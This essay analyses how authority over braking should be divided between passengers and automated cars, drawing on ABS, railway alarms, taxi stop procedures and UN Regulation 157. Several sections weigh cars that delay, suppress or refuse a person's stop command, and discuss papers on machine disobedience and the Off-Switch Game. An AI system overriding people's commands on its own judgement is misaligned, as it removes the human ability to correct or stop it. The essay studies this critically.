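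ABS also works from wheel speeds that it measures directly. An automated car has some information that is nearly as good, such as radar measurements of the distance to the van and how quickly the gap is closing. But it has to infer whether the object ahead is steel or plastic and whether the van's driver is paying attention, and its explanation for the passenger's alarm is mostly a guess.

When ABS detects a fault, it switches off, lights a warning lamp and leaves the driver with ordinary brakes, so the worst outcome is usually a car that brakes like one built before ABS. A fault in a system that can block a stop is much worse, because the passenger loses the brake just when the software is unreliable. A car with no pedal may have no backup, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* predicted that such cars would make everyone a nervous passenger.

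Anti-lock brakes almost never protect one person by endangering another, because keeping the wheels turning helps the driver and nearly everyone nearby. Braking gently for the sake of the van may protect the van's driver but put the passenger at greater risk, and the design of anti-lock brakes offers no guidance on how to weigh one person's safety against the other's.

### Shaping, delaying and refusing

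The claim that a car may limit its passenger's braking covers three different powers. The car might control how hard it brakes, while still starting at once and braking until it stops. It might instead delay the stop, or prevent it entirely.

ABS strongly supports shaping a passenger's braking command when the aim is to prevent a skid. An automated car should not lock its wheels because a passenger pressed the brake pedal hard. Toyota planned Guardian, a more ambitious system for cars with a human driver. The driver stays in control unless the system predicts a crash, and it then makes a correction in coordination with the driver's actions. In 2019 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute, compared it to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and software determines how to move the control surfaces.

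Adjusting the braking force to suit the traffic is harder to justify, because softer braking can amount to refusing the command. The car travelling at 110 km/h can stop in about 58 m at 8 m/s², but needs about 93 m if it limits itself to 5 m/s² because of the van. If the object is 100 m away, the car still stops in time and the van's driver has a better chance of avoiding a collision. If the object is 80 m away, the same limit means the car hits it at about 42 km/h. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the object is, which the car has to judge.

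The comparison lends some support to delaying braking, but only for short periods. Drivers with ABS accept a longer stop on gravel in return for steering. If someone presses the brake when the car is halfway over a level crossing, there is a similarly good reason to clear the rails first. J3016 also allows some systems to delay handing over control, though that concerns who drives. A delay adds more distance at higher speeds, and at 110 km/h the car travels about 31 m farther for each second before braking begins. To resemble ABS, a delay would need a specific reason and a definite end, such as the moment when the rear of the car leaves the rails. If it continues until the software determines that stopping is safe, it could last for the rest of the trip.

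Anti-lock brakes offer no real support for letting a car refuse a braking command, so refusal needs a separate argument. In Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman argue for something close to refusal on other grounds. They say that people stop paying attention when a car drives well, and that splitting responsibility for driving between a person and a machine is dangerous because each may leave the job to the other. This is a good reason not to expect a distracted passenger to take over the steering. It is a weaker reason to ignore the brake, since a passenger who presses it has at least noticed something and wants the car to stop, rather than to take over the driving.

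In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) makes a more general case for machines that sometimes disobey, using the guide dog as a model. A guide dog stays where it is if its blind handler tells it to go forward when a car is coming. A machine that does this well would follow five steps. It starts with a standing objective, such as keeping the person safe, then identifies the person's current objective and infers how the person plans to achieve it. Next, it checks whether the plan conflicts with either objective. If there is a conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or overrides the command.

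A brake pedal gives the car very little information for the third step, because a press conveys urgency but not a reason, and there is hardly time to ask for one. A guide dog that disobeys leaves its handler standing on the pavement, delayed by a few seconds if the dog was wrong, whereas a car that refuses to stop leaves its passenger travelling at 110 km/h. The guide dog example therefore fits a car that refuses to set off much better than one that refuses to brake.

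In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose that users may overrule a machine's refusal if the command would endanger the users themselves, since people can accept risks to themselves, but not if it would endanger others, who have not agreed to the risk. They also propose that the machine should always give its reasons, and that a user who insists should accept liability for the result.

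Under this proposal, the car's best reason for refusing a hard stop is the danger to the van's driver. But the proposal assumes that the car has correctly identified who is in danger. If the object is a beam, carrying on may also kill people in other vehicles. The car also can't explain its refusal, receive an objection and transfer liability in the second or two before it reaches the object. The proposal is more practical for slow decisions, such as how to respond when a taxi passenger demands an illegal U-turn, which is one of the paper's examples.

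*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a clearer, mathematical account of when disobedience is beneficial. It models a robot that can disable its own off switch and a human who may want to press it. Let *u* be the value to the human of the robot carrying on, compared with stopping. The robot doesn't know *u*. If it ignores the human, it gets the average value of *u*. If it leaves the switch alone, and the human presses it exactly when *u* is negative, it gets the average of *u* with every negative value replaced by zero, which can't be lower. A robot that is unsure what is good for the human therefore has a reason to let the human stop it. This reason weakens as the human makes more mistakes, and disappears if the robot is certain of *u*.

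The motorway case shows how much depends on that certainty. Suppose that passengers would brake for 8 in 10 beams and for 2 in 10 harmless bags. If the software puts the chance of a beam at 5% before the passenger acts, the press raises it to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

If a wrongful refusal is again nine times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold is 10% and the car should brake. If the software starts at 0.1%, the same press raises the chance only to about 0.4%, and the car should keep going. The passenger is equally reliable in both cases. Only the software's initial confidence differs, and that can be very high even when the software has misread an object. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for refusal requires evidence that the software's confidence is justified, particularly for rare objects, and not just better sensors.

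*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reaches a similar result about human preferences. A robot that always obeys gives up the chance to do better than the person. But a robot that can disobey will do so too often if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and it may then do worse than a robot that simply follows orders. An automated car could model collisions and delay well but not account for a passenger's chest pain, and so treat a reasonable request to stop as an error. The paper also gives an example of a command the car should ignore, in which a child accidentally switches it to manual driving. A child who presses the brake is a harder case, because the child may have seen a hazard.

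A brake pedal could work like Boeing's heavier controls, a compromise that none of these papers develops. The pedal could resist when the software predicts that a hard stop would cause a crash, and give way if the person keeps pressing. This would prevent hard braking when someone's foot slipped, but still allow it when they were sure. If the pedal took one second to give way at 110 km/h, the car would travel half its shortest braking distance before it began to brake.

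## The view that passengers should request a stop and the car should choose how

A passenger who smells smoke knows that the car should stop but may not know where. On a third view, the passenger should therefore decide only that the car should stop, and the car should decide how hard to brake and where to stop. Railways already divide the decision in roughly this way, except that a human driver chooses the place. Two fires in the same Japanese tunnel show that rules denying the driver this choice can be dangerous.

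### Two fires in the Hokuriku Tunnel

At about 1:10 on the morning of 6 November 1972, passengers on the night express *Kitaguni* found a fire in the dining car and told a conductor. The train was in the 13.87 km Hokuriku Tunnel in Fukui prefecture. Japanese National Railways required a burning train to stop at once, wherever it was, so the driver stopped 5.3 km from the entrance.

Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire*, reconstructed what followed. Extinguishers failed, and most of the crew went to uncouple the dining car. They separated it from the cars behind but not from those in front, then decided to drive the front of the train out of the tunnel. At about 1:52 the power failed, and the control centre refused to restore it for fear of electrocuting people. Passengers waited nearly an hour for an order to leave, which never reached everyone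 in the front cars. A train that had stopped on the other track picked up about 250 people and backed out of the tunnel.

The fire killed 29 passengers and one crew member and injured 714 people, according to Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*. Carbon monoxide caused all 30 deaths. NZPA-Reuter's *Suffocation deaths in rail tunnel* reported an early count of at least 28 deaths the same day.

Another driver had earlier broken the rule in the same tunnel, and nobody was hurt. On 6 December 1969, fire broke out in the generator car of the sleeper train *Nihonkai*, which had about 500 people aboard. The driver judged that stopping in the tunnel would hamper both escape and firefighting, and kept going for about five minutes while the crew moved passengers out of the two cars nearest the fire. The train stopped 300 m beyond the exit, and firefighters put out the fire. Japanese National Railways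 disciplined the driver, and Hisamune and Nakayama list that punishment among the reasons why the *Kitaguni* crew obeyed the rule three years later.

After the 1972 fire, the railway told drivers to leave the tunnel before stopping if the train could still run, and it withdrew the 1969 driver's penalty. Trains normally took about ten minutes to pass through, so the *Kitaguni* could probably have covered the remaining 8.6 km in six or seven minutes. Hisamune and Nakayama think driving out would have greatly reduced the casualties. That seems likely, though the *Kitaguni* had farther to go than the *Nihonkai* and had passengers on both sides of the fire, while all the *Nihonkai*'s passengers were behind it.

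A policy of driving on can also fail. In November 1996, a train carrying lorries through the Channel Tunnel caught fire. The policy was to continue to England, but the driver stopped 19 km inside the tunnel after a warning of a serious fault. Thick smoke surrounded the passenger coach, and all 34 people escaped into a separate service tunnel. The right place to stop therefore depends on whether the train still works and on what surrounds it, and a rule can only partly anticipate these conditions. According to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*, a report on a later train fire in Hokkaido, Japanese rail companies urged drivers not to stop in tunnels or on bridges but gave no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in a tunnel.

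On the *Kitaguni*, passengers found the fire first, but the driver knew how far away the exit was. A stop request is meant to use both kinds of knowledge.

### How a train's passenger alarm works

The European Union's technical rules for passenger trains (2025) require this division of labour. Every compartment and entrance area, except toilets and the gangways between cars, must have an alarm that anyone can pull. The response to an alarm depends on where the train is.

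When a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is away from a platform, a light and a sound alert the driver, but the train does not brake immediately. The driver has 10 seconds, plus or minus one, to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver acknowledges it, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop. BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system*, the British edition of the European standard for these alarms, lists among the system's aims allowing the driver to "keep the train moving or to stop the train at a ...". If the driver does not respond, the train brakes automatically. The driver can override that braking at any time, but passengers cannot cancel the alarm.

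At a platform, or while the train is leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly, and the driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped completely. This period begins when the doors lock and ends when the train has partly left the platform. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the LOC & PAS TSI* (2021), manufacturers may set the end at about 100 m of travel or 10 seconds after the train starts moving, among other options.

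The European Union's rules give no reason for the exception, but they treat an alarm failure during departure as something that could kill or severely injure someone. The obvious danger is a person caught in a door or between the train and the platform. A passenger may see this when the driver cannot, and ten seconds would be too long to wait. A platform is also one of the best places for a train to stop, so stopping immediately there has few drawbacks.

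Passengers who pull the alarm also need to know that it worked. If the driver acknowledges the alarm, the train must show this at the place where it was pulled, for example with a light or sound, and the European Union Agency for Railways advises doing so within the ten seconds. If the driver does not acknowledge it, passengers can tell from the braking that the alarm worked. The driver can also open a speech link to the passenger or to staff on board.

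Under the same rules, if staff have switched off the alarm system or it has failed, the cab must display a permanent warning and pulling the alarm must apply the brakes directly, although the driver may still override them. A passenger's pull therefore has a more direct effect when the system cannot alert the driver in the usual way.

A car could copy most of this arrangement, but ten seconds would be too long. A train at 160 km/h covers about 440 m in that time, usually on a track that signals keep clear of other trains. A car at 110 km/h covers about 306 m, and in the motorway case it would reach the object long before the ten seconds were up. Automated cars would have to respond much faster, which should be possible because no driver has to notice a light in the cab.

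### Misuse on trains

New York's subway lets passengers brake the train directly. The operator recorded 1,748 uses of the emergency brake in 2023, which caused 7,365 delays, but only 30 of those uses (1.7%) were for actual emergencies, according to FOX 5 New York's *Pranksters pulling emergency brakes on subways pose real danger to passengers*. If the only choices were to obey every pull or none, obeying would do less harm only if ignoring a real emergency were more than 57 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily. That may well be true when a passenger is trapped, but the case for obeying every pull is less secure than it first appears.

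A needless stop can also contribute to a later accident. In January 2024, vandals pulled the brake on a New York train and the crew could not reset it, so the train went out of service. On its way to the depot it passed a red signal and collided with another train, injuring 26 people, according to amNewYork's *MTA chief says most subway emergency brake pulls are caused by vandals*. The vandals did not cause the train to pass the signal, but without them it would have been carrying passengers.

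The New York subway's operator tells passengers to use the intercom instead of the brake even in most fires, crimes and medical emergencies, and to pull the brake only if the train's movement puts someone in immediate danger. European trains apply much the same distinction automatically by responding differently at platforms, but in New York the passenger has to make it.

British figures combine justified and unjustified use. In the year to August 2019, passengers set off alarms more than 8,500 times and caused over 174,000 minutes of delay, according to BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*. That is about 20 minutes per alarm, but only around one alarm for every 200,000 journeys. Card-Jones reported in *Greater Anglia trains suffers 17 hours of rail delays* that one operator, Greater Anglia, recorded 89 alarms between April and early September 2021,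 13% of them from passengers who needed help. In India, people pull the alarm chain because they are late or want to get off between scheduled stops. The authorities held more than 5,100 people for misuse in the Delhi division in 2025, according to The Patriot's *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain in Delhi Divison*.

People can also disagree about what counts as misuse. BBC News interviewed Sam Jennings, a wheelchair user, after staff had repeatedly failed to bring a ramp to the train. Jennings said that being unable to get off at the right station was an emergency, and the train company agreed that using the alarm would have been justified.

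These rates probably overstate the problem for driverless taxis. A taxi company usually knows who booked the ride, so a prankster is less anonymous than on a crowded train, and stopping the taxi delays their own journey. But a taxi that stops in a traffic lane lacks the signals that protect a train stopped between stations.

### A stopping procedure for driverless taxis

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) applies the idea to cars that drive themselves on every trip and carry paying passengers. The consortium, an industry group, recommends that every such taxi have an emergency stop control that is always available. Its reasons for a passenger to use one include a cabin fire, violence between passengers, an earthquake and a collapsed bridge. The recommended response runs roughly as follows:

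1. The passenger uses the control, and the car immediately shows that it has received the request, for example by slowing down or speaking.
2. The car looks for a stopping place that is immediately available, outside the traffic lanes and low in risk.
3. If it finds one, it stops there.
4. If it does not, it makes a controlled stop in its present lane.
5. It may then switch on its hazard lights, warn passengers about passing vehicles and stay put until the fleet operator clears it to move.
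6. If it may be there indefinitely, it holds itself still by a method that does not need power.

Suppose a taxi is travelling at 60 km/h on a city road when its passenger smells burning and presses the stop button. There is an empty lay-by 90 m ahead. The car immediately starts braking at about 1.5 m/s² and stops in the lay-by after 11 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² in its lane would have stopped it in 35 m and about 4 seconds. Using the lay-by keeps the passenger in the smoke for another seven seconds but lets them open the door away from traffic. The car could reach the lay-by and stop in about 7.5 seconds if it held its speed and braked later, but the passenger would feel no braking for the first three seconds and might think the button was broken.

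If a delivery van is already in the lay-by, the car has to find another space, which might be 500 m away, or half a minute's drive at the same speed. The consortium does not define "immediately available" in seconds or metres, though for a passenger in a burning car that definition matters more than any other part of the procedure. A sensible limit would also depend on the reason for the request, since a half-minute wait is harmless for someone who feels sick. The button does not indicate the reason, but the consortium notes that cabin sensors or a call with fleet staff might.

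A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, took a looser position. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommends that every driverless fleet vehicle at Levels 4 and 5 have an emergency stop control, an emergency call control or both. A taxi with only a call button would comply, though its passengers might have no direct way to make the car stop. The document also covers communication with passengers and fleet staff, dealings with other road users, and what to do after the stop.

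The 2020 best practice acknowledges that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against the risk of unexpected results in traffic. It justifies giving passengers some control largely as a way to build public trust. That aim is reasonable, but preventing injuries is a stronger basis for design, because a button can reassure people for years without anyone learning whether it works well in a fire.

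A patent for a driverless car instead describes separate buttons for an ordinary stop and an emergency stop. The passenger's choice of button gives the car some of the information that a single control doesn't provide. Someone who has spotted a friend on the pavement can request an ordinary stop and wait for a convenient space, while someone in a smoke-filled cabin can request an emergency stop. But a frightened passenger may press whichever button is nearer.

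### Designing the button

An emergency control must be easy to use on purpose and hard to use by accident, but most measures that help with one make the other worse. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguishes misuse, in which passengers misunderstand the control, from abuse, in which they deliberately defeat its safeguards. It suggests warning labels, careful placement and a control that takes two motions to operate, but says more research is needed to determine which combination works best.

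Trains already use two-step controls. On newer New York subway cars, a passenger must open a compartment before pulling the brake, while older cars have a simple cord. The New York figures do not separate the two types, so they cannot show whether the extra step deters anyone. The step probably does more to prevent accidental stops than to deter determined vandals.

The European Union's rules for emergency door handles on trains offer a more flexible model. They allow a handle that works only below 10 km/h to need just one action, but require at least two for a handle that works at any speed. A car could likewise accept a single press at walking pace, when a mistaken stop does little harm, and require a second action on a motorway. But the second action would take extra time when the car is moving fastest.

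A person with weak hands may also be unable to lift a cover and then press a button, and a blind passenger may not find a button placed out of the way to prevent accidental use. The consortium asks developers to consider such passengers and allows other ways of requesting a stop, provided that the main control is still there. The European Union requires the devices that train passengers use to call for help to have visual and tactile symbols and to give a visible and audible signal when used. In a car, every seat and wheelchair space would need a control within reach.

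Immediate feedback matters because a passenger who notices no response may press again or try to open the door. Slowing down gives that feedback and begins to reduce the danger. A car travelling at 110 km/h that brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² slows to about 88 km/h in three seconds and loses roughly a third of its kinetic energy. A van driver behind has a good chance of responding safely, and the car uses those three seconds to look for a place to stop.

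It is harder to decide whether passengers should be able to cancel a request, and the consortium leaves that question to future research. Cancelling would help after an accidental press, or when the car is about to stop somewhere the passenger can see is dangerous. But if one passenger is attacking another, the attacker could cancel the victim's request. On trains, only the driver can override the braking, which prevents this. In a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent would be remote staff who speak to the passengers before releasing the car.

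### A pause instead of a stop

An emergency stop may also be a poor fit for small worries. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes it from a temporary intervention, which changes what an automated system does for a limited time. The system stays active in the background and then resumes. An emergency stop may require an awkward restart, and people who expect this tend to put up with a problem or find a way round it.

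Herrmann's main example is a lorry's emergency braking system, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins a motorway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off near slip roads and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it comes back on and signals this to the driver. Another example is a self-parking car that a driver pauses while small children walk past.

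The same idea would suit a passenger who thinks the taxi is going too fast in fog. Slowing down for a minute causes almost no disruption, and the passenger can request it early, before there is an emergency. Under the consortium's procedure, a stop might leave the same passenger waiting in a traffic lane for permission to continue, which gives them a good reason not to press the button until the situation looks very bad.

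Herrmann says people must be able to reach such controls as quickly as an emergency stop button, end the intervention easily and see when it starts and finishes. Herrmann also says the system should record interventions, because repeated ones in the same situation suggest that its designers need to change something. If passengers keep asking taxis to slow down at one junction, for instance, the fleet operator should probably find out why. The proposal remains largely theoretical, since Herrmann found no complete interface of this kind to test, and the problems it addresses are too rare and unpredictable to reproduce easily in a laboratory.

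### Koopman's hard cases

A car that chooses how to stop also has to decide whose requests to accept. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer, writes in Safe Autonomy's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022) that an eight-year-old who does not want to go to school should probably not be able to get out in the middle of a motorway. But a 14-year-old may be mature enough to demand a stop when the car is driving into floodwater, or to lead a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke from a burning battery.

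Age is not a reliable test either, because a drunk adult with a driving licence may have worse judgement than the 14-year-old. Koopman asks whether the car should disable the control for drunk passengers, or whether the law should forbid them from entering a car that has one. Either option would be awkward, because getting drunk people home safely is one of the most attractive uses of a driverless taxi.

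Some of these problems become easier if the car treats stopping and opening the doors as separate decisions. It could stop on the shoulder for the eight-year-old but keep the doors locked until an adult has spoken to the child. In a cabin fire, however, a locked door could be fatal, so the car would need a reliable way to detect smoke or a manual release that a child could use. Even a request to get out at a red light can be unclear. The passenger may be in no danger, but Koopman points out that a parent may have set the destination.

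Passengers can also be in danger because the car is standing still. Someone may be trying to break in at a traffic light, or a wildfire may be approaching while the car refuses to drive through smoke. A stop button does not help these passengers, who need a way to make the car go. Koopman doubts that anyone could list every reason for an override in advance and weigh each one. The request model does not need a complete list of reasons to stop, because passengers can request a stop without giving a reason, but it provides no equivalent for passengers who need to leave.

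Companies often propose remote staff as the solution to such cases. Koopman objects that they are expensive and will be hard to scale up, and that waiting for them could itself be dangerous. Demand would also arrive all at once in a natural disaster or on New Year's Eve. If a flood prompted 1,000 taxi passengers to call at the same moment, and 20 staff were on duty and spent three minutes on each call, the last caller would wait almost two and a half hours.

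This objection is strong against a taxi with only a call button, but weaker against the 2019 procedure, under which the car stops without waiting for anyone and needs the operator only to clear it afterwards. But a taxi stopped in a traffic lane during the flood might still stay there for those two and a half hours, in the way of ambulances and people trying to leave.

### If the car has misread the road

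The main objection to a stop request is that it may be worthless when the passenger needs it most. Suppose again that the object on the motorway is a steel beam, 100 m ahead, which the software has classed as an empty bag. When the passenger presses the button, the car heads for a clear stretch of shoulder 200 m ahead and hits the beam on the way. In Koopman's flood, a car that mistakes deep water for wet tarmac could likewise drive farther in while looking for a good place to stop.

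The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium assumes that the car "maintains situational awareness" while it carries out the stop. That is reasonable if the cabin is on fire, but not if the car has misread the road. The railway precedent is weakest in the second case, because a train driver who receives an alarm is a second person with a separate view of the situation, whereas a driverless car's passenger sends the request to the same software whose mistake may have prompted it.

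Supporters can reasonably reply that most of the emergencies on the consortium's list have little to do with how the car is driving. Smoke, illness and violence in the cabin do not affect the car's ability to detect what is on the road, so it can still choose a suitable place to stop. This is a good argument for having the button, but the passenger who has seen the beam is no better protected than before.

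A more direct remedy is for the car to start slowing as soon as the passenger asks and choose a place to stop afterwards, as the advice on feedback already suggests. If it slows at 2 m/s², it still hits the beam at about 83 km/h. At 4 m/s², it hits the beam at about 42 km/h, with roughly a seventh of its original energy. Gentle braking shows the passenger that the car has responded, but only fairly hard braking makes the crash much less severe, and it again raises the risk that the van behind will hit the car.

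Designers could also borrow the railways' rule for a broken alarm, so that a request triggers an immediate stop in lane whenever the car detects a fault in its own sensors or software. Stopping in lane is easier for a faulty car than pulling over. But the railway rule works because the cab can show that the alarm system is out of order. A car that misjudges a beam with high confidence has detected no fault, so it would follow its normal procedure.

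The remaining option is to let the passenger insist. One press would ask the car to choose a place to stop. A second press, or holding the button down, would make it brake firmly in its lane at once, while the software kept steering and prevented the wheels from locking. None of the proposals for cars described here includes this, although separate ordinary and emergency buttons come close. For the second press to work when the software has made an undetected mistake, it would need its own connection to the brakes. The design would also bring back much of the risk that a stop request is meant to remove, since a passenger who is wrong about the bag could press twice and stop the car in front of the van.

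## How current rules divide authority over the brakes

No major set of rules follows only one of the three views. The most detailed, UN Regulation 157 on Level 3 motorway driving, normally gives a person's braking priority but lets the car reduce or block that braking when it would cause a crash. If the person does not respond to an alert, the car determines where to stop. The regulation covers only people who may have to drive. Rules for passengers are newer and much less detailed, and some are not yet in force.

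### The brake pedal under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h. The regulation binds manufacturers that seek approval under it. It calls the person behind the wheel the driver even when the system is driving, whereas SAE International calls this person the fallback user.

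According to the regulation's introduction, this person can override the system "at any time", but the clauses limit that power. Under clause 6.3.2, a person who brakes harder than the system takes over control of the car's speed. A light press while the system is already braking hard changes nothing, so the pedal can add braking but not reduce it. The accelerator has less authority. Under clause 6.3.3, it "may" override the system, and only if the car still meets the regulation's other requirements, such as avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions. Together, the two clauses are close to the rule that supporters of a passenger's brake need.

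An override does not by itself switch the system off. Under clause 6.2.5.1, braking does so only if the person is also holding the steering wheel. If a startled person stamps on the pedal halfway round a bend without holding the wheel, the car therefore keeps steering. The off switch must require a deliberate action, such as a double press, and the person must also have control of the steering at that moment.

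A firm press on either pedal also starts a transition demand, which alerts the person to take over. Clause 6.3.4 sets a "reasonable threshold" for the press to exclude accidental contact, but gives no figure. The regulation thus treats braking partly as a sign that the person may need to drive, even if they only wanted to stop.

### When the car may resist

Clause 6.2.5.3 lets the system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of an imminent collision has passed. An emergency manoeuvre includes any braking by the system above 5 m/s² and can include swerving. Someone who grabs the wheel in alarm may therefore be unable to stop the manoeuvre.

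Clause 6.3.6 goes further by allowing the system to reduce or suppress the effect of any steering, brake or accelerator input if it has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input". This writes the second view into law. It also allows more intervention than anti-lock brakes provide, because suppressing a brake command can mean not braking at all. The clause permits this intervention but does not require it, so a manufacturer whose cars always obey the pedal also complies.

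Whether the van in the motorway case counts as an imminent collision risk is unclear. The regulation defines such a risk as one that leads to a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. This wording suits an obstacle ahead, but read literally it also covers a van about to hit the car from behind, since no amount of braking by the car would prevent that. The car should at least be able to detect the van, because systems may exceed 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, and changing lanes requires rear-facing sensors.

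If the software has misclassified a steel beam as a bag, clause 6.3.6 does not protect the person, since it would let the system suppress the braking because of the van. The system still has a general duty to avoid preventable collisions, but it would rely on the same error when trying to meet that duty.

Clause 6.3.7 creates another gap by letting the manufacturer use "different strategies" for overrides after a severe failure of the car or the system. The manufacturer must declare these strategies, and independent assessors must judge how they affect a safe handover. This flexibility is reasonable because full braking could, for instance, make the car harder to control after a sudden loss of tyre pressure. But it makes the pedal a weaker backup, because the pedal's effect then depends on the manufacturer having predicted the fault.

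### A hard press with no hands on the wheel

Suppose that a fallback user travelling at 110 km/h looks up from a film, sees the dark object and stamps on the brake without touching the wheel. The system was holding a steady speed and detects no danger from behind. Under Regulation 157, roughly the following happens:

1. The person is braking harder than the system, so the pedal determines how quickly the car slows.
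2. The firm press starts a transition demand, with a visual warning and a sound or vibration.
3. Nobody is holding the wheel, so the system stays on and keeps steering.
4. If the person keeps braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in its lane within 4 seconds. Its hazard lights must come on within 5 seconds of stopping.
5. If the person does nothing more, a minimal risk manoeuvre follows, at the earliest 10 seconds after the alert began. The car is already stationary, so the main effect is that the system switches off. The car then stays put until someone drives it.

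If the person instead brakes for one second and lets go, the car slows to about 81 km/h and the system keeps driving. The system may slow the car further while the alert continues, but it must not stop the car unless the situation requires it. When the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, the system chooses a stopping place and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it had held 81 km/h until then, the car would stop about 16 seconds and 290 m after the person first touched the pedal, far too late for an object 100 m ahead. Frightened people often brake in short stabs, as the drivers of runaway cars did, so this case matters at least as much as the first.

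If the person takes hold of the wheel while braking, the system switches off and the person has control. No other feature may then automatically take over continuous steering or speed control, though emergency braking and stability control stay on.

With the van close behind, the outcome depends on the manufacturer's choices. One car might brake as hard as the person asks. Under clause 6.3.6, another might brake at 4 m/s² or not brake at all. All three responses could comply with the rules, and the person in the seat may not know how their car will respond.

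### A British proposal to drop the word "override"

In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to Regulation 157 and removing a reference to foot controls from clause 10.1.1, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under formal review. The Council of the EU had listed Regulation 157 and Regulation 13-H, which covers car brakes, among the rules that governments might amend that June.

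Changing "override" to "deactivate" would correct one inaccuracy, since clause 6.3.6 lets the system suppress a person's input. The phrase "at any time" would still be inaccurate, because clause 6.2.5.3 allows a delay before deactivation. The stated guarantee would also cover switching the system off instead of braking, which is less useful to someone who wants the car to stop.

### The UN rules of June 2026

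Regulation 157 covers one kind of Level 3 system. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general, including those with no fallback user. The first, Regulation 185, applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Under it, governments approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The second is a global technical regulation with largely parallel content (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). It has no direct legal effect until a country writes it into national law.

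Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 as the start date.

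Both sets of rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out its evidence that the system is safe. More of the detail on braking will therefore probably come from manufacturers and the authorities that assess them, and less from fixed figures such as the 5 m/s² in Regulation 157.

The rules require a fallback user to be correctly seated, able to take over and touching the steering control before the deactivation procedure ends, according to *Automated Driving Roles*. The person must also be looking at the parts of the view that matter for driving, which proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Pressing the brake would therefore not be enough to switch the system off, much as under Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the forum amended the fallback requirements shortly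 before adoption.

By October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, had proposed changes to the deactivation clauses, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. They warned that readers could think the text requires a system to begin handing over control whenever a user asks. For systems that need no fallback user, they would allow the handover to begin only if the system judges that the person is available to drive.

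They also want the handover to be gradual. The system would reduce its control as the person takes over, and increase it again if the car began responding unsafely. If the person was not properly engaged in time, the system would end the handover. If the person had requested the handover, the system could then continue the trip instead of stopping. This is sensible for someone who asked to drive and then changed their mind, but worse for someone who asked because the car's driving frightened them and then froze, since the car would keep going. A separate way to request a stop would avoid this problem.

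The October papers discuss people who want to drive much more than passengers' requests to stop. A British paper discusses why a vehicle might enter a mitigated risk condition, the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. Reasons include collisions, faults, failed handovers, a remote command to end automated driving and leaving the conditions the system is designed for. GlobalAutoRegs' summary does not list a passenger's request among the reasons.

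Other parts of the rules would still affect how a manufacturer designs a stop button. They restrict unreasonable disruption of traffic, which a needless stop in a busy lane might well cause. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also summarises a note on the guidance from SAE International, which adds that a system that has left its intended conditions must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user. Both points favour a car that looks for a good stopping place over one that brakes at once, but neither establishes how long a passenger in a smoke-filled cabin should have to wait.

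### Regional and national rules

Regional and national rules differ in whether they require a control, a person who can use it, or a company that must respond.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Person covered | Effect on braking or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, for EU approval of fully automated vehicles | On-board operator | Can request a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| US federal brake standard | Yes | Person in the driver's seat | The car must have a foot brake, though a proposal would exempt cars that never have a human driver |
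| California testing rules | Yes, for permit holders | Test driver | Must be able to take over immediately |
| German Road Traffic Act | Yes | Driver of a car with automated functions | Can override or switch off the system |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | From July 2027 for new types, and July 2028 for all | Mainly the fallback user at Level 3 | The car makes a minimal risk manoeuvre if nobody takes over |
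| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, but not fully in force | User-in-charge, and passengers indirectly | On trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must respond to problems |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026. The regulation provides for an on-board operator, a person in the vehicle who does not drive but can switch the system on or off, request certain manoeuvres and help passengers. A shuttle bus attendant could fill this role. The operator's request for a minimal risk manoeuvre fits the third view because the system still does the driving.

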